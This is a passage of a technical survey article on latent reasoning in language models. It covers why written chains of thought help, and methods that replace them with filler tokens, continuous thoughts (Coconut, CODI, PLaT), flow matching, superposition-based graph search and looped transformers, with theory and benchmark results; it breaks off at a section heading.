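# Latent and internalized reasoning: does machine planning need language?

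## What written reasoning does for a language model

Latent reasoning is computation that a language model carries out in its internal activations, without putting the intermediate steps into words. Most leading AI systems also reason in words. Before answering, they write out a deliberation, often a long one, and the answer builds on it. Since about 2023, researchers have tried several ways to remove this text while keeping the ability it provides. Their results bear on whether a machine needs language to plan.

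A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run, called a forward pass, goes through a stack of layers and produces one token. In the transformer, the design of most current models, each layer includes an operation called attention, which lets every position in the text use information from earlier positions. The list of numbers that represents one position at one layer is a hidden state. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text's path through the model as a series of hidden states, which a last step converts back into probabilities over tokens. What the layers compute depends on the model's weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts.

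A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

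### How models came to write at length

Written reasoning in language models began with prompting. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, and separately Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, found that models did better on hard questions when the prompt led them to reason step by step. Developers then trained models to do this using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

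DeepSeek trained an intermediate model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without giving it human-written solutions to copy. It started from a base model that had only been pretrained to predict large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that fixed rules set the reward by checking whether the answer matched, whether the code ran and whether the output kept to the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Its responses grew longer as training went on, and it began to go back over what it had written, often after a "wait" or an "alternatively", a pattern that *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) documents.

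Those rewards did not favor readable prose, and R1-Zero's text was hard to read and switched between languages. For the released R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on written chains of thought and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, added a reward for staying in one language. Developers therefore partly choose whether a finished product's reasoning is readable. The method spread quickly, and an undated newsletter article, Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reports that developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in every major general-purpose model.

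### Planning, and a small route to find

Planning means choosing a sequence of steps by working out where candidate steps lead before committing to them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with improvising, using a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that improvises finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, while a model that plans chooses "rabbit" beforehand and writes the line to lead up to it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so some planning happens without written deliberation. It does not seem to reach far ahead in ordinary reasoning text. Experiments in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from hidden states. Except in tasks with a very regular structure, the true token was among the top five guesses more than half the time only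 for the next two positions.

A small map shows why a language model can plan only a short way ahead without writing out its steps. Three roads leave a town called Start. One runs through Ash and Dell to Gale, another through Birch and Elm to Holt, and the third through Cole and Fenn to Jarrow. The model gets the nine links in scrambled order and has to name the first town on the way to Holt. The links out of Start do not show which road leads there, so the natural method is to work backwards from Holt to Elm, and then from Elm to Birch. Attention can scan all nine links at once, but it cannot look up which town leads to Elm until it has found Elm. Computations of this sort are serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before.

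In the simplest scheme, one layer finds Elm and stores it in a hidden state, and the next layer uses Elm to find Birch. If each road had twenty towns, the model would need nineteen look-ups, and a model with twelve layers would run out of layers. Writing removes this limit because each written token gives the model another forward pass. After the model outputs "Elm", the token joins the text, and the next pass starts again at the bottom layer with Elm among its inputs.

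A transformer can look ahead more than one step per layer, though. If Birch's hidden state records that Elm is one step on, and Elm's records that Holt is one step on, one layer can join these into a two-step path, and the next layer can join two-step paths into four-step ones. The small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) learned to do this for every point on the map at once. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a transformer with *k* layers, for *k* of three or more, can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, which is 33 steps for eight layers and 513 for twelve. The number of layers still limits how far a transformer can look ahead, but in theory that limit is high.

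Trained models have fallen well short of it. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used maps like the one above and rewarded models only for choosing the right first town. It counted each town on a road as one planning step, so the road to Holt has three. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch managed three steps but failed at four, and adding layers did not help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, managed five. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in the prompt, managed seven. Models that learned a strategy on short roads could use it on roads of up to eight steps, which they could not learn from directly. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the strategy. Models trained to write out the backward trace solved 20-step maps after 20 training updates.

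Graph search of this kind tests planning, as do mazes and Sudoku, because a solver has to reject moves that look fine locally but fail later. Arithmetic word problems test multi-step reasoning more broadly. Their steps depend on one another, but often only one sequence makes sense. Even a search task can mislead. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* warns that habit and trial-and-error learning can produce behaviour that looks like planning, and the same is true of models. On randomly generated maps the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a model trained on them in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* did badly on longer searches. Roads of equal length, as in the example, remove that shortcut.

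### Five jobs of written text

A chain of thought helps a model in several ways, and a method that removes the words may eliminate only some of those benefits.

Written steps let a transformer do more serial computation, and the theory here is firm. Without them, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that logic circuits of fixed depth can solve. If it writes *T* steps, it can solve anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer still cannot, on standard assumptions, tell whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. Opaque serial depth is the longest computation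 a model can do between readable pieces of text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that planning with uncertain outcomes is one of the problems that theorists believe shallow circuits cannot solve.

The same written tokens also serve as memory, which is a separate function. A depth-first search follows one path to its end, returns to the last junction and tries another, so it has to keep track of where it has been. For a map of *N* points, there are up to 2^*N* possible sets of visited points. A written trace makes this record available to every later pass, and Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers then suffice for the whole search. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and explain that text suits it because a written token is the only way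 for a result from a late layer to get back to an early one. Search is still hard to learn, however, and the transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* had difficulty with larger maps even when they could write out their steps.

Reasoning in text also lets a model use a skill it learned from human writing. Pretraining exposes it to proofs, worked solutions and arguments in which people try something and change their minds. Korbak and colleagues describe a "natural language prior", a strong tendency to use the chain of thought much as people use language. R1-Zero probably drew on this. Its rewards included no worked reasoning, yet it produced recognisable deliberation, which the base model must already have been able to produce. A planner that works in some other medium has to learn the skill another way.

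Written reasoning is also made of discrete tokens, so a developer can sample ten continuations from the same point, check each one with a program, and reward the step that went right. This is harder with hidden vectors. In *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey sympathetic to latent methods, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concede that direct supervision is difficult when nobody can observe the steps, and that the hidden reasoning may drift as a result. They object to written reasoning because much of it is filler such as "so" and "the", and because converting a continuous state into a fixed vocabulary loses information. Both points can be true, since the same conversion that loses information also produces definite steps that a developer can grade.

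Finally, models communicate through text. Users state their goals in it, and agents, which are models that can act on a computer through software, use it to write search queries and commands. People can also read a chain of thought to see what a system is doing, so readable reasoning is useful for oversight whether or not it improves accuracy.

### Three readings of "essential"

General theories of planning do not specify a medium, such as language. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, defines planning as any computation that takes a model of an environment and produces or improves a way of acting in it. In one example, a program learns a maze of 47 positions without using language. It took about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route with no planning, and about three when it simulated fifty moves for every real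 one. Game-playing planners such as AlphaZero also reached superhuman strength without language. Yet the most capable general systems, which write software and prove theorems, came to plan in ordinary language. That could reflect something about planning in general, or it could be an accident of which training data was available.

"Language is essential to planning" can mean three things, and evidence for one may leave the others open. The first is that a model that can't use words while it runs will plan worse than a model of similar size that can. The second is that a model has to learn from written steps but can afterwards plan without them. In a small example of this, Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer on written backward traces and then gradually removed the text. On maps with two roads, it could then plan six steps in one pass, twice as many as when it was trained on answers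 alone, though the gain did not fully carry over to more complex maps. The third is that language is essential only for open-ended tasks. A maze has fixed rules and a fixed goal, which are all a model needs to plan without words, whereas a request to organise a conference arrives in words and depends on much that people have written down.

### What a fair test looks like

Deleting the chain of thought removes most of the five jobs at once, so the drop in accuracy does not show which of them mattered. A fair test removes one job, keeps the rest, and compares the result with a model of the same size that writes its steps. Xu and colleagues' comparison on maps, five steps without text and twenty with it, is not such a test because the models that wrote differed in two ways. They had extra forward passes, and they were trained on every intermediate step, while the models that did not write were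 trained only on the final answer.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to track an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations, which must be taken in order. Some models had no written reasoning but were given the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of guidance cannot explain their failures. A two-layer model could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110, no matter how long the list was. Models that wrote one result per rotation were right every time, even on the longest lists, which had 128 rotations. Models that wrote a result for only every second rotation, or less often, did no better than guessing.

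The same researchers also altered finished chains of thought. Replacing a chain with filler tokens of equal length keeps the extra positions but removes the content. This cut accuracy on the rotation task from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, where guessing gives 1.7%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by only 4.5 points at most, because the sentence stating the answer was still there. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain.

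Tampering is a weak test of whether words are necessary, because it stops a model from writing after the model has learned to rely on it. A model trained without written reasoning might cope better. He and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that any transformer that runs a fixed number of times, however it was trained, has the same kind of limit on serial tasks once the inputs are long enough. The theorem applies to a fixed number of hidden steps as well as to a fixed number of words, but it leaves room for wordless steps whose number grows with the problem. A test of a wordless method therefore needs problems too long for a single pass to solve, and a count of the hidden steps the method took.

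## Replacing written steps with continuous thoughts

The simplest way to take the words out of a chain of thought is to replace them with filler tokens. He and colleagues did this to finished chains, but a model can also be trained with the filler. Each filler token adds a position where every layer can compute something, and later positions can use the result. But it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom one, because its input is the same whatever the model has worked out. Filler tokens therefore give the model more room to compute in parallel but no extra serial steps, so they are a good control for methods that replace written steps with something richer.

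### Blank tokens in small models

The main experiments with blanks date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that were small even then. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) pretrained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on web text with "pause" tokens scattered through it. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer, and ignored any output before the last pause. The larger model beat a conventionally trained model of the same size on eight of the nine tasks. The biggest gain, 18% in exact-match score, came on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and GSM8K accuracy fell.

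Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task on which filler such as dots should help. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, in which the model must report whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. With twelve strings, the model was right every time when given a row of dots. Without the dots, even after five times as much training, it reached 66%, which is close to guessing on this data. The dots help because 3SUM splits into independent pieces that can be computed in parallel. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair of strings, and the next layer can check for a third string that cancels it.

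The same reasoning shows where dots stop helping. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens still solves only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, so dots should not let it trace connections through a large graph. Models also had trouble learning to use the dots. Those trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the puzzle, and success required mixing in worked solutions that listed the pair sums. With ordinary worked solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, eight of nine training runs transferred nothing to the dots. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, then leading commercial models, gained nothing from filler on standard benchmarks.

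### Feeding the hidden state back

In December 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. When a model writes, the next forward pass normally starts from the embedding of the token it has just produced, the fixed list of numbers that represents that token at the bottom layer. Coconut skips the choice of a token and feeds the last hidden state from the top layer back in as the next input. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought.

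On the map with the road to Holt, the pass that finds Elm would give the next pass a vector instead of the word "Elm". Six continuous thoughts therefore give the model as many extra serial passes as six written tokens. The vectors stay in the context, so later passes can attend to them as they would to text. Unlike a token, a vector does not have to stand for one word.

One marker token opens the sequence of continuous thoughts and another closes it, after which the model writes its answer in ordinary words. The researchers trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, but it worked about as well as always using the same number of thoughts, so they fixed the number.

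Training is the difficult part, because the right vectors are unknown. Hao and colleagues started from solved problems with written steps and replaced the steps in stages. The model first learns to write the whole solution. In the next stage, one or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step, and the model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer. Then the second step is replaced, and so on until only the question, the vectors and the answer remain. The training loss counts only the remaining text, so it pushes the vectors to make that text easier to predict, not to resemble the steps they replaced. The training signal can pass back through a vector to the forward pass that produced it, which would not be possible with a sampled word. The drawback is that a solution with *n* thoughts needs *n* + 1 forward passes one after another during training, which is hard to parallelise.

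The base model was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose small version has about 124 million parameters. Besides GSM8K, Hao and colleagues used two logic tests built from statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus". ProntoQA is the easier one. They built ProsQA so that its statements form a network with many misleading branches. The model has to find which of two conclusions follows, and the longest solutions have six steps. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Continuous thoughts count as tokens, but pause tokens do not.

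| Training and inference method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Pause tokens, trained on answers only | 16.4% (2.2) | 77.7% (3.0) | 75.9% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
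| Same stages, steps deleted and not replaced | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens in place of vectors | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

The staged training accounts for nearly all of Coconut's gain on ProsQA, the result that drew attention. Coconut beat written reasoning there by almost 20 points with less than a third of the tokens, but a model that went through the same staged training with no vectors reached 95.5%, and one with pause tokens reached 96.6% (bottom two rows). GPT-2 can evidently learn to solve ProsQA in a single pass, so ProsQA can't show whether extra hidden steps help. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) later supported this with causal tests, finding that removing the thoughts left graph-task accuracy unchanged for most models but lowered arithmetic accuracy.

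Feeding the hidden state back does improve accuracy on GSM8K. Coconut scored ten points higher than a model trained the same way with pause tokens, and its accuracy rose steadily as the number of vectors per written step went from zero to one to two. GSM8K is also the task on which Coconut trails written reasoning, by nearly nine points. Without staged training, Coconut did slightly worse than a model that answers directly, so the vectors helped only a model that had first learned from written solutions.

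Hao and colleagues instead attribute the ProsQA result to search. The model that wrote its steps often committed to a wrong branch early and then invented a link to get out of the dead end. To see what Coconut was doing, they let it run for one or two thoughts and then made it continue in words. One question concerned a character called Alex, who belonged to four categories. After one thought, the most probable next category had a probability of only 0.33. After two, a descendant of a different category had reached 0.87. They interpret this as breadth-first search, which examines all the places one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. This is plausible, but the model that wrote its steps was a weak comparison because its training solutions showed only the correct path, so it never saw how to search in text.

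### Learning from the written solution all at once

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap on GSM8K to training in stages, because if the model forgets something at one stage, the error carries into all the later ones. It uses the same continuous thoughts but trains them in a single stage by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that is given more information.

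One set of weights does two tasks on every training problem. As teacher, it reads the question and learns to write the steps and the answer. As student, it reads the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then gives the answer. Both runs pass through the phrase "The answer is:", and at its colon the teacher's hidden states reflect everything in the written steps. CODI trains the student to reproduce those states. The total loss is

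α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(alignment),

where the first two terms measure errors in the predicted text, and the third is the absolute difference between the student's and the teacher's hidden states at the colon, averaged over all layers. The weights α, β and γ set the balance. The alignment term changes only the student's side, so the teacher does not drift towards the student. Shen and colleagues also cut the last written step from the teacher's input, because otherwise the teacher can copy the answer from it and its hidden state holds little reasoning. With that step left in, accuracy on GPT-2 fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Without the alignment term it fell to 24.5%.

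On GSM8K with GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% against 44.1% for written steps, using 8 tokens where the written solutions averaged 25. This was the first time continuous thoughts had matched written steps on the benchmark. Both methods were more accurate with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, but written steps led by 61.6% to 55.6%. The training solutions in these tests were bare equations such as "10÷5=2". Training on solutions written in full sentences lowered both methods' scores. CODI was then about level with written steps on GPT-2 (35.3% against 34.8%) and behind on Llama (49.7% against 54.1%).

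The size of the gap depends on how the written model picks its tokens. Shen and colleagues used nearly deterministic sampling. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods again with much more randomness, and on the one-billion-parameter Llama, CODI scored 54.6% and written steps scored 50.0%. CODI probably led more because random choices can introduce an error at any token of a written solution than because its vectors had improved. On a three-billion-parameter Llama, the written model led 58.9% to 57.2%.

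CODI's vectors can be partly read by passing them through the model's output layer, as if each were about to become a word. The top candidates often include an intermediate result from a written solution. Among correctly answered problems, all the intermediate results appeared in 97% of those with one and 75% of those with three. The vectors seem to hold more than these numbers, because a GPT-2 trained to write only the numbers scored 34.0%. Using more than six thoughts did not help, and Shen and colleagues suggest that most problems in the set don't need more.

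### Plans that turn into words on demand

PLaT, a system by Wang and colleagues, separates planning from writing. A planner produces a series of vectors from the question, and a second model, the decoder, turns each vector into a piece of text up to eight tokens long. The text never goes back to the planner. The decoder receives only the current vector, without the question or its own earlier text, so each vector has to contain the substance of its segment. The decoder is trained to reproduce the written solution piece by piece. At run time the system keeps planning until the decoded text reaches an answer, so a harder problem can take more vectors, whereas Coconut and CODI ran for a fixed number.

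With the one-billion-parameter Llama, PLaT got 36.2% of GSM8K problems right on the first try, well behind both CODI and written steps. The planner's vectors are always the same for a given question, but the decoder can put them into words in many ways, so repeated tries can give different answers. With 128 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 80.6% of problems with PLaT, 72.4% with CODI and 93.2% with written steps. A system that could check candidate answers would therefore do better with PLaT than with CODI, and better still with written steps.

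Another approach refines all the thoughts together instead of producing them one at a time. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, first train a compressor that turns a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers, and a decoder that turns the vectors back into text. During training, the reasoning model receives these vectors blended with random noise and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the vectors, a technique known as flow matching. To answer a new question, it starts from pure noise and moves along its predicted direction in 20 small steps, updating all eight vectors at each step. It then writes the answer.

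Their most instructive finding is that more faithful compression made the model reason worse. Going from 8 vectors to 32 raised the share of solutions that the decoder could restore word for word from 96.8% to 99.4%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. At run time the model has to produce the vectors from the question alone, so every extra detail they encode is one more thing to get right. The wording of the solutions was one such detail. Accuracy was 48.6% when the vectors encoded bare equations and 40.9% when they encoded full sentences.

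On grade-school arithmetic, a model of one billion parameters trained with the full method reached 97% of the accuracy of written steps in a quarter of the time. The last training stage uses new questions with answers but no written solutions. The model proposes several thoughts for each question, the decoder turns them into text, and training keeps the ones that lead to the right answer. This slightly reduces the dependence on written steps, although the compressor that defines the vectors still learned from them. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design in which a small extra network produces all the vectors in one pass. It reports better results than the built-in switch between long and short reasoning in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

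### The hardest match with written reasoning

Grade-school arithmetic in models of a few billion parameters is an easy test. The hardest tasks on which continuous thoughts have matched written reasoning are competition problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) applies GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind many reasoning models, to latent steps. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) compares this method with GRPO applied to written reasoning. The latent version scored 80.4% on MATH-500, against 75.2% for written reasoning. It also led on the 2024 AIME, by 26.6% to 16.6%, and on the 2025 AIME, by 23.2% to 19.8%. Written reasoning stayed ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 38.3% to 36.7%. Without reinforcement learning, when both versions learned only from worked solutions, the latent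 one trailed on all four tests.

Two features of the method limit what it can show about planning without language. First, its latent steps are close to words. At each step the model computes its usual probabilities over the vocabulary, keeps part of that distribution and turns it into a single vector in the space of word embeddings, roughly a blend of several candidate words. Second, the chains are long, averaging about 1,650 steps over the four tests, compared with about 5,470 tokens for written reasoning. The method therefore shortens written reasoning by a factor of 3.3 but still uses many serial steps.

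Methods with few vectors do much worse on such problems. *CALR*, published in October 2026, gives a model with eight billion parameters 32 continuous vectors and scores 55.7% on MATH-500, the best result among the latent methods it tested at that size. *Latent-GRPO* reached 80.4% with an average of 929 steps. The base models and training differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap fits the theorem by He and colleagues that any fixed number of hidden steps is too few for a long enough serial problem.

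Mixing written and latent steps has worked better than removing text completely. *Selective Latent Thinking* writes out the numbers and calculations, where precision matters, and keeps the rest latent, which raised the average over the four tests from 41.7% to 43.4%. In *LaTER* (2026), Qwen3-14B explores a problem in latent steps for a limited time and then checks the solution in writing. It scored 80% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, ten points (three problems) above ordinary written reasoning, with a third fewer tokens. The model is larger and the score higher than in *Latent-GRPO*, but most of the text remained, so the result doesn't show planning without words.

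### A whole search frontier in one vector

In theory, continuous thoughts could do more than shorten reasoning chains. A written token represents one thing, while a vector can be the sum of several embeddings. If those embeddings point in sufficiently different directions, a later layer can still detect which ones are in the sum. Researchers call this superposition, and Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) use it to build a search algorithm in *Reasoning by Superposition*.

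The problem is graph reachability. The model gets a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which it can reach from the start, and it has to name that one. Let *V*_c be the set of points reachable within *c* steps, and let *u*_v be the embedding of point *v*. Zhu and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer whose *c*-th continuous thought is

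*t*_c = (1/√|*V*_c|) · Σ *u*_v, summed over all *v* in *V*_c.

In words, the thought is the sum of the embeddings of every point reached so far, scaled to length one.

An example graph has six points (R, A, B, C, D and E) and five links (R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D and E→C). The start is R and the candidates are D and E. Each point has its own coordinate, in the order listed.

| Thought | Points it contains | Vector |
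|---|---|---|
| *t*_0 | R | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| *t*_1 | R, A, B | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0, 0) |
| *t*_2 | R, A, B, C, D | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0) |

The first layer marks each link with its start and end. The second layer compares the current thought with the start of every link at once. For *t*_1, the links from R, A and B each score 0.58, and the link from E scores 0. Attention then adds the ends of the matching links, A, B, C and D, to the current thought. A final operation removes stray small values, evens out the rest and rescales the vector to give *t*_2. The model then compares *t*_2 with the two candidates. D scores 0.45 and E scores 0, so the answer is D.

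A model that writes out its steps has to choose A or B after R. If it chooses A, it goes on to C, reaches a dead end, and has to go back and try B before it gets to D. A wrong guess adds little work here, but the extra work grows quickly with branching. If every point leads to two new ones and the search goes ten links deep, there are 2,047 points. Ten continuous thoughts cover them all, while a written search that follows one branch at a time may have to visit nearly every one.

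In general, the construction needs as many thoughts as the graph's diameter *D*, the greatest number of links on any shortest route between two points. For text, Zhu and colleagues cite a construction by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that takes on the order of *n*² written steps for *n* points. This was the best result they knew of, and they leave finding the minimum to future work. Text probably needs fewer steps. A depth-first search enters and backs out of each point once, so its trace needs only about 2*n* entries, and Ma and Sojoudi have shown that two layers are enough for a search that keeps a written trace.

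Taking fewer steps requires a wider vector. Each point needs its own direction, so the vector grows with the number of points it might have to hold. The theorem also covers only whether a route exists, whereas a plan must specify the route. In the example, *t*_2 records that D is reachable but not that the route goes through B. The model could work that out from the earlier thoughts, which remain in its context, but it would need further steps.

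Zhu and colleagues also checked whether training finds this solution. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four steps. With continuous thoughts it was almost always right. When trained to write its steps, a network of the same size scored about 75% and a twelve-layer one 83%. In the network trained with continuous thoughts, the first thought gave links from reachable points an average attention score of 2.12 and other links 0.04. The vectors gave more weight to the points that the search had just reached, especially those on the correct route. A version trained on points picked at random from the edge of the search did equally well and showed a similar pattern, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on training solutions that show only the correct route. The follow-up *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training produces such vectors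 on the same problem.

This is better evidence than the GPT-2 result on ProsQA, because a two-layer model has much less capacity to solve the problem in one pass. But the models that write out their steps again learned only from correct routes, so the experiment compares parallel search with models that must choose correctly at every junction. Aswal and colleagues found that GPT-2 shows the same apparent search pattern with pause tokens in place of vectors, so the pattern alone does not prove that the fed-back vectors produce it.

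### Depth, size and chance

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the argument beyond graphs of towns or categories to any computation, described as a network of small operations that each use the results of earlier ones. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation must wait for the one before. Adding 64 numbers in pairs takes 63 additions, so the size is about 63, but the depth is only 6 because the additions can be done in 6 rounds, with all those in a round happening at once. According to Xu and Sato's theorems, written reasoning can carry out any such computation in a number of steps proportional to its size, and latent reasoning can do it in a number proportional to its depth. The step counts differ because written text records one result per token, while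 a sufficiently wide vector can hold the results of a whole round.

They also prove that when the number of steps grows as log^*k* *n* for an input of length *n*, latent reasoning can solve every problem in TC^*k*, the class of problems that circuits of reasonable size and that depth can solve. Written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve only problems in the next class down, TC^(*k*−1). If the two classes differ, as theorists generally believe, some problems need fewer latent steps than written ones.

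These results assume a latent model wide enough for every intermediate result in a round, and the theory allows a different model for each input length. The comparison also counts a latent step the same as a written token, although a latent step can take much more arithmetic. Xu and Sato defend this because a chip can do the extra arithmetic in parallel, so the delay is similar.

For their experiments they used transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, because Coconut was harder to train. One task was to combine 64 operations that must stay in order, which is closely related to the rotation task that He and colleagues used. The looped model scored 0.8% with four repetitions and 100% with six. Combining 64 items in pairs takes six rounds, so the model may have learned to combine them that way. The written model needed 32 steps. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model reached 99.4%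 with four repetitions, while the written model reached 82.5% after 64 steps. The written model did better on two other tasks. It decided graph connectivity perfectly with 64 steps, while the looped model scored 99.0% with eight repetitions. On edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another, the written model scored 94.8% and the looped model 90.7%.

Pairing works only when a computation has independent parts. If each operation necessarily depends on the result of the previous one, the computation's depth equals its size, and the theorems don't show that a latent model needs fewer steps.

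Written reasoning has an advantage on problems where random choices help, such as estimating how many ways there are to colour a map so that no neighbours match, or picking one of those colourings uniformly at random. Counting the colourings exactly is usually infeasible, but a program that makes many random choices can often estimate the number well. A model that reasons in text can run such a program in its chain of thought, because each sampled token is a random choice. The latent models in Xu and Sato's analysis compute each vector deterministically and sample only when they write the answer. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can therefore solve some counting and sampling problems that latent reasoning cannot, provided that randomness makes some approximate counting easier. In their colouring experiment, the written model spread its answers fairly evenly over the valid colourings,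 while the looped model kept returning to a smaller set.

Planning under uncertainty often depends on this kind of sampling, as when a planner simulates many ways a move could turn out. But the advantage comes from randomness, and generating text is only one way to introduce it. Ouali and colleagues start every thought from fresh noise, so the same question can lead to different thoughts, and *Latent-GRPO* can add randomness to its latent steps. With 64 such attempts per problem, *Latent-GRPO* found a correct answer to more than half of the AIME problems. Xu and Sato's proof covers deterministic latent models, so it does not apply to either method.

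## Running the same layers repeatedly: recurrent depth

Continuous thoughts give a model more serial steps by adding positions to its context. A looped transformer adds serial steps within a single position by running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Each pass uses the same weights, so the extra depth adds no parameters. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and the number of times the layers run for one token is the loop count.

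### How the loop works

Most looped models have three parts. A few entry layers turn the text into hidden states. A block of middle layers then runs repeatedly, each time starting from the states that the previous run left behind. A few exit layers turn the last of these states into probabilities for the next token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, write this as

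*e* = *P*(*x*), then *s*_i = *R*(*e*, *s*_(i−1)) for *i* = 1 to *r*, then *p* = *C*(*s*_r).

Here *x* is the text, *P* the entry layers, *R* the repeated block, *C* the exit layers, *r* the loop count and *p* the probabilities. The starting state *s*_0 is random noise.

Suppose a model has one entry layer, a repeated block of two layers and one exit layer. If the block runs three times, the text goes through 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 8 layers, although the model stores the weights of only four. Each further loop adds two more layers of processing.

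The block receives *e* on every loop because a repeated procedure needs its data at every step. On the map with the road to Holt, the block could find Elm and store it in the first loop, then use Elm to find Birch in the second, but only if it can still read the list of links. A road of twenty towns requires nineteen look-ups, which would take nineteen loops and no new weights.

Looping gives a model more serial computation but few of the other benefits of written text. It adds no new positions, and each loop overwrites the previous state, so the model has little room to record which paths a search has already tried. Developers also can't grade a single loop as easily as a written step. Unlike Coconut and CODI, which learned from worked solutions, looped models have the advantage that they can learn to use their loops by predicting the next token in ordinary text.

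Recurrent depth goes back to the Universal Transformer (Dehghani et al., 2018), which applied the same layer repeatedly and learned when to stop. ALBERT, a 2019 language model, reused its layers a fixed number of times, mainly to save memory. According to *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026), the approach then lay largely dormant until 2025, when looped models with billions of parameters did well.

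### Huginn

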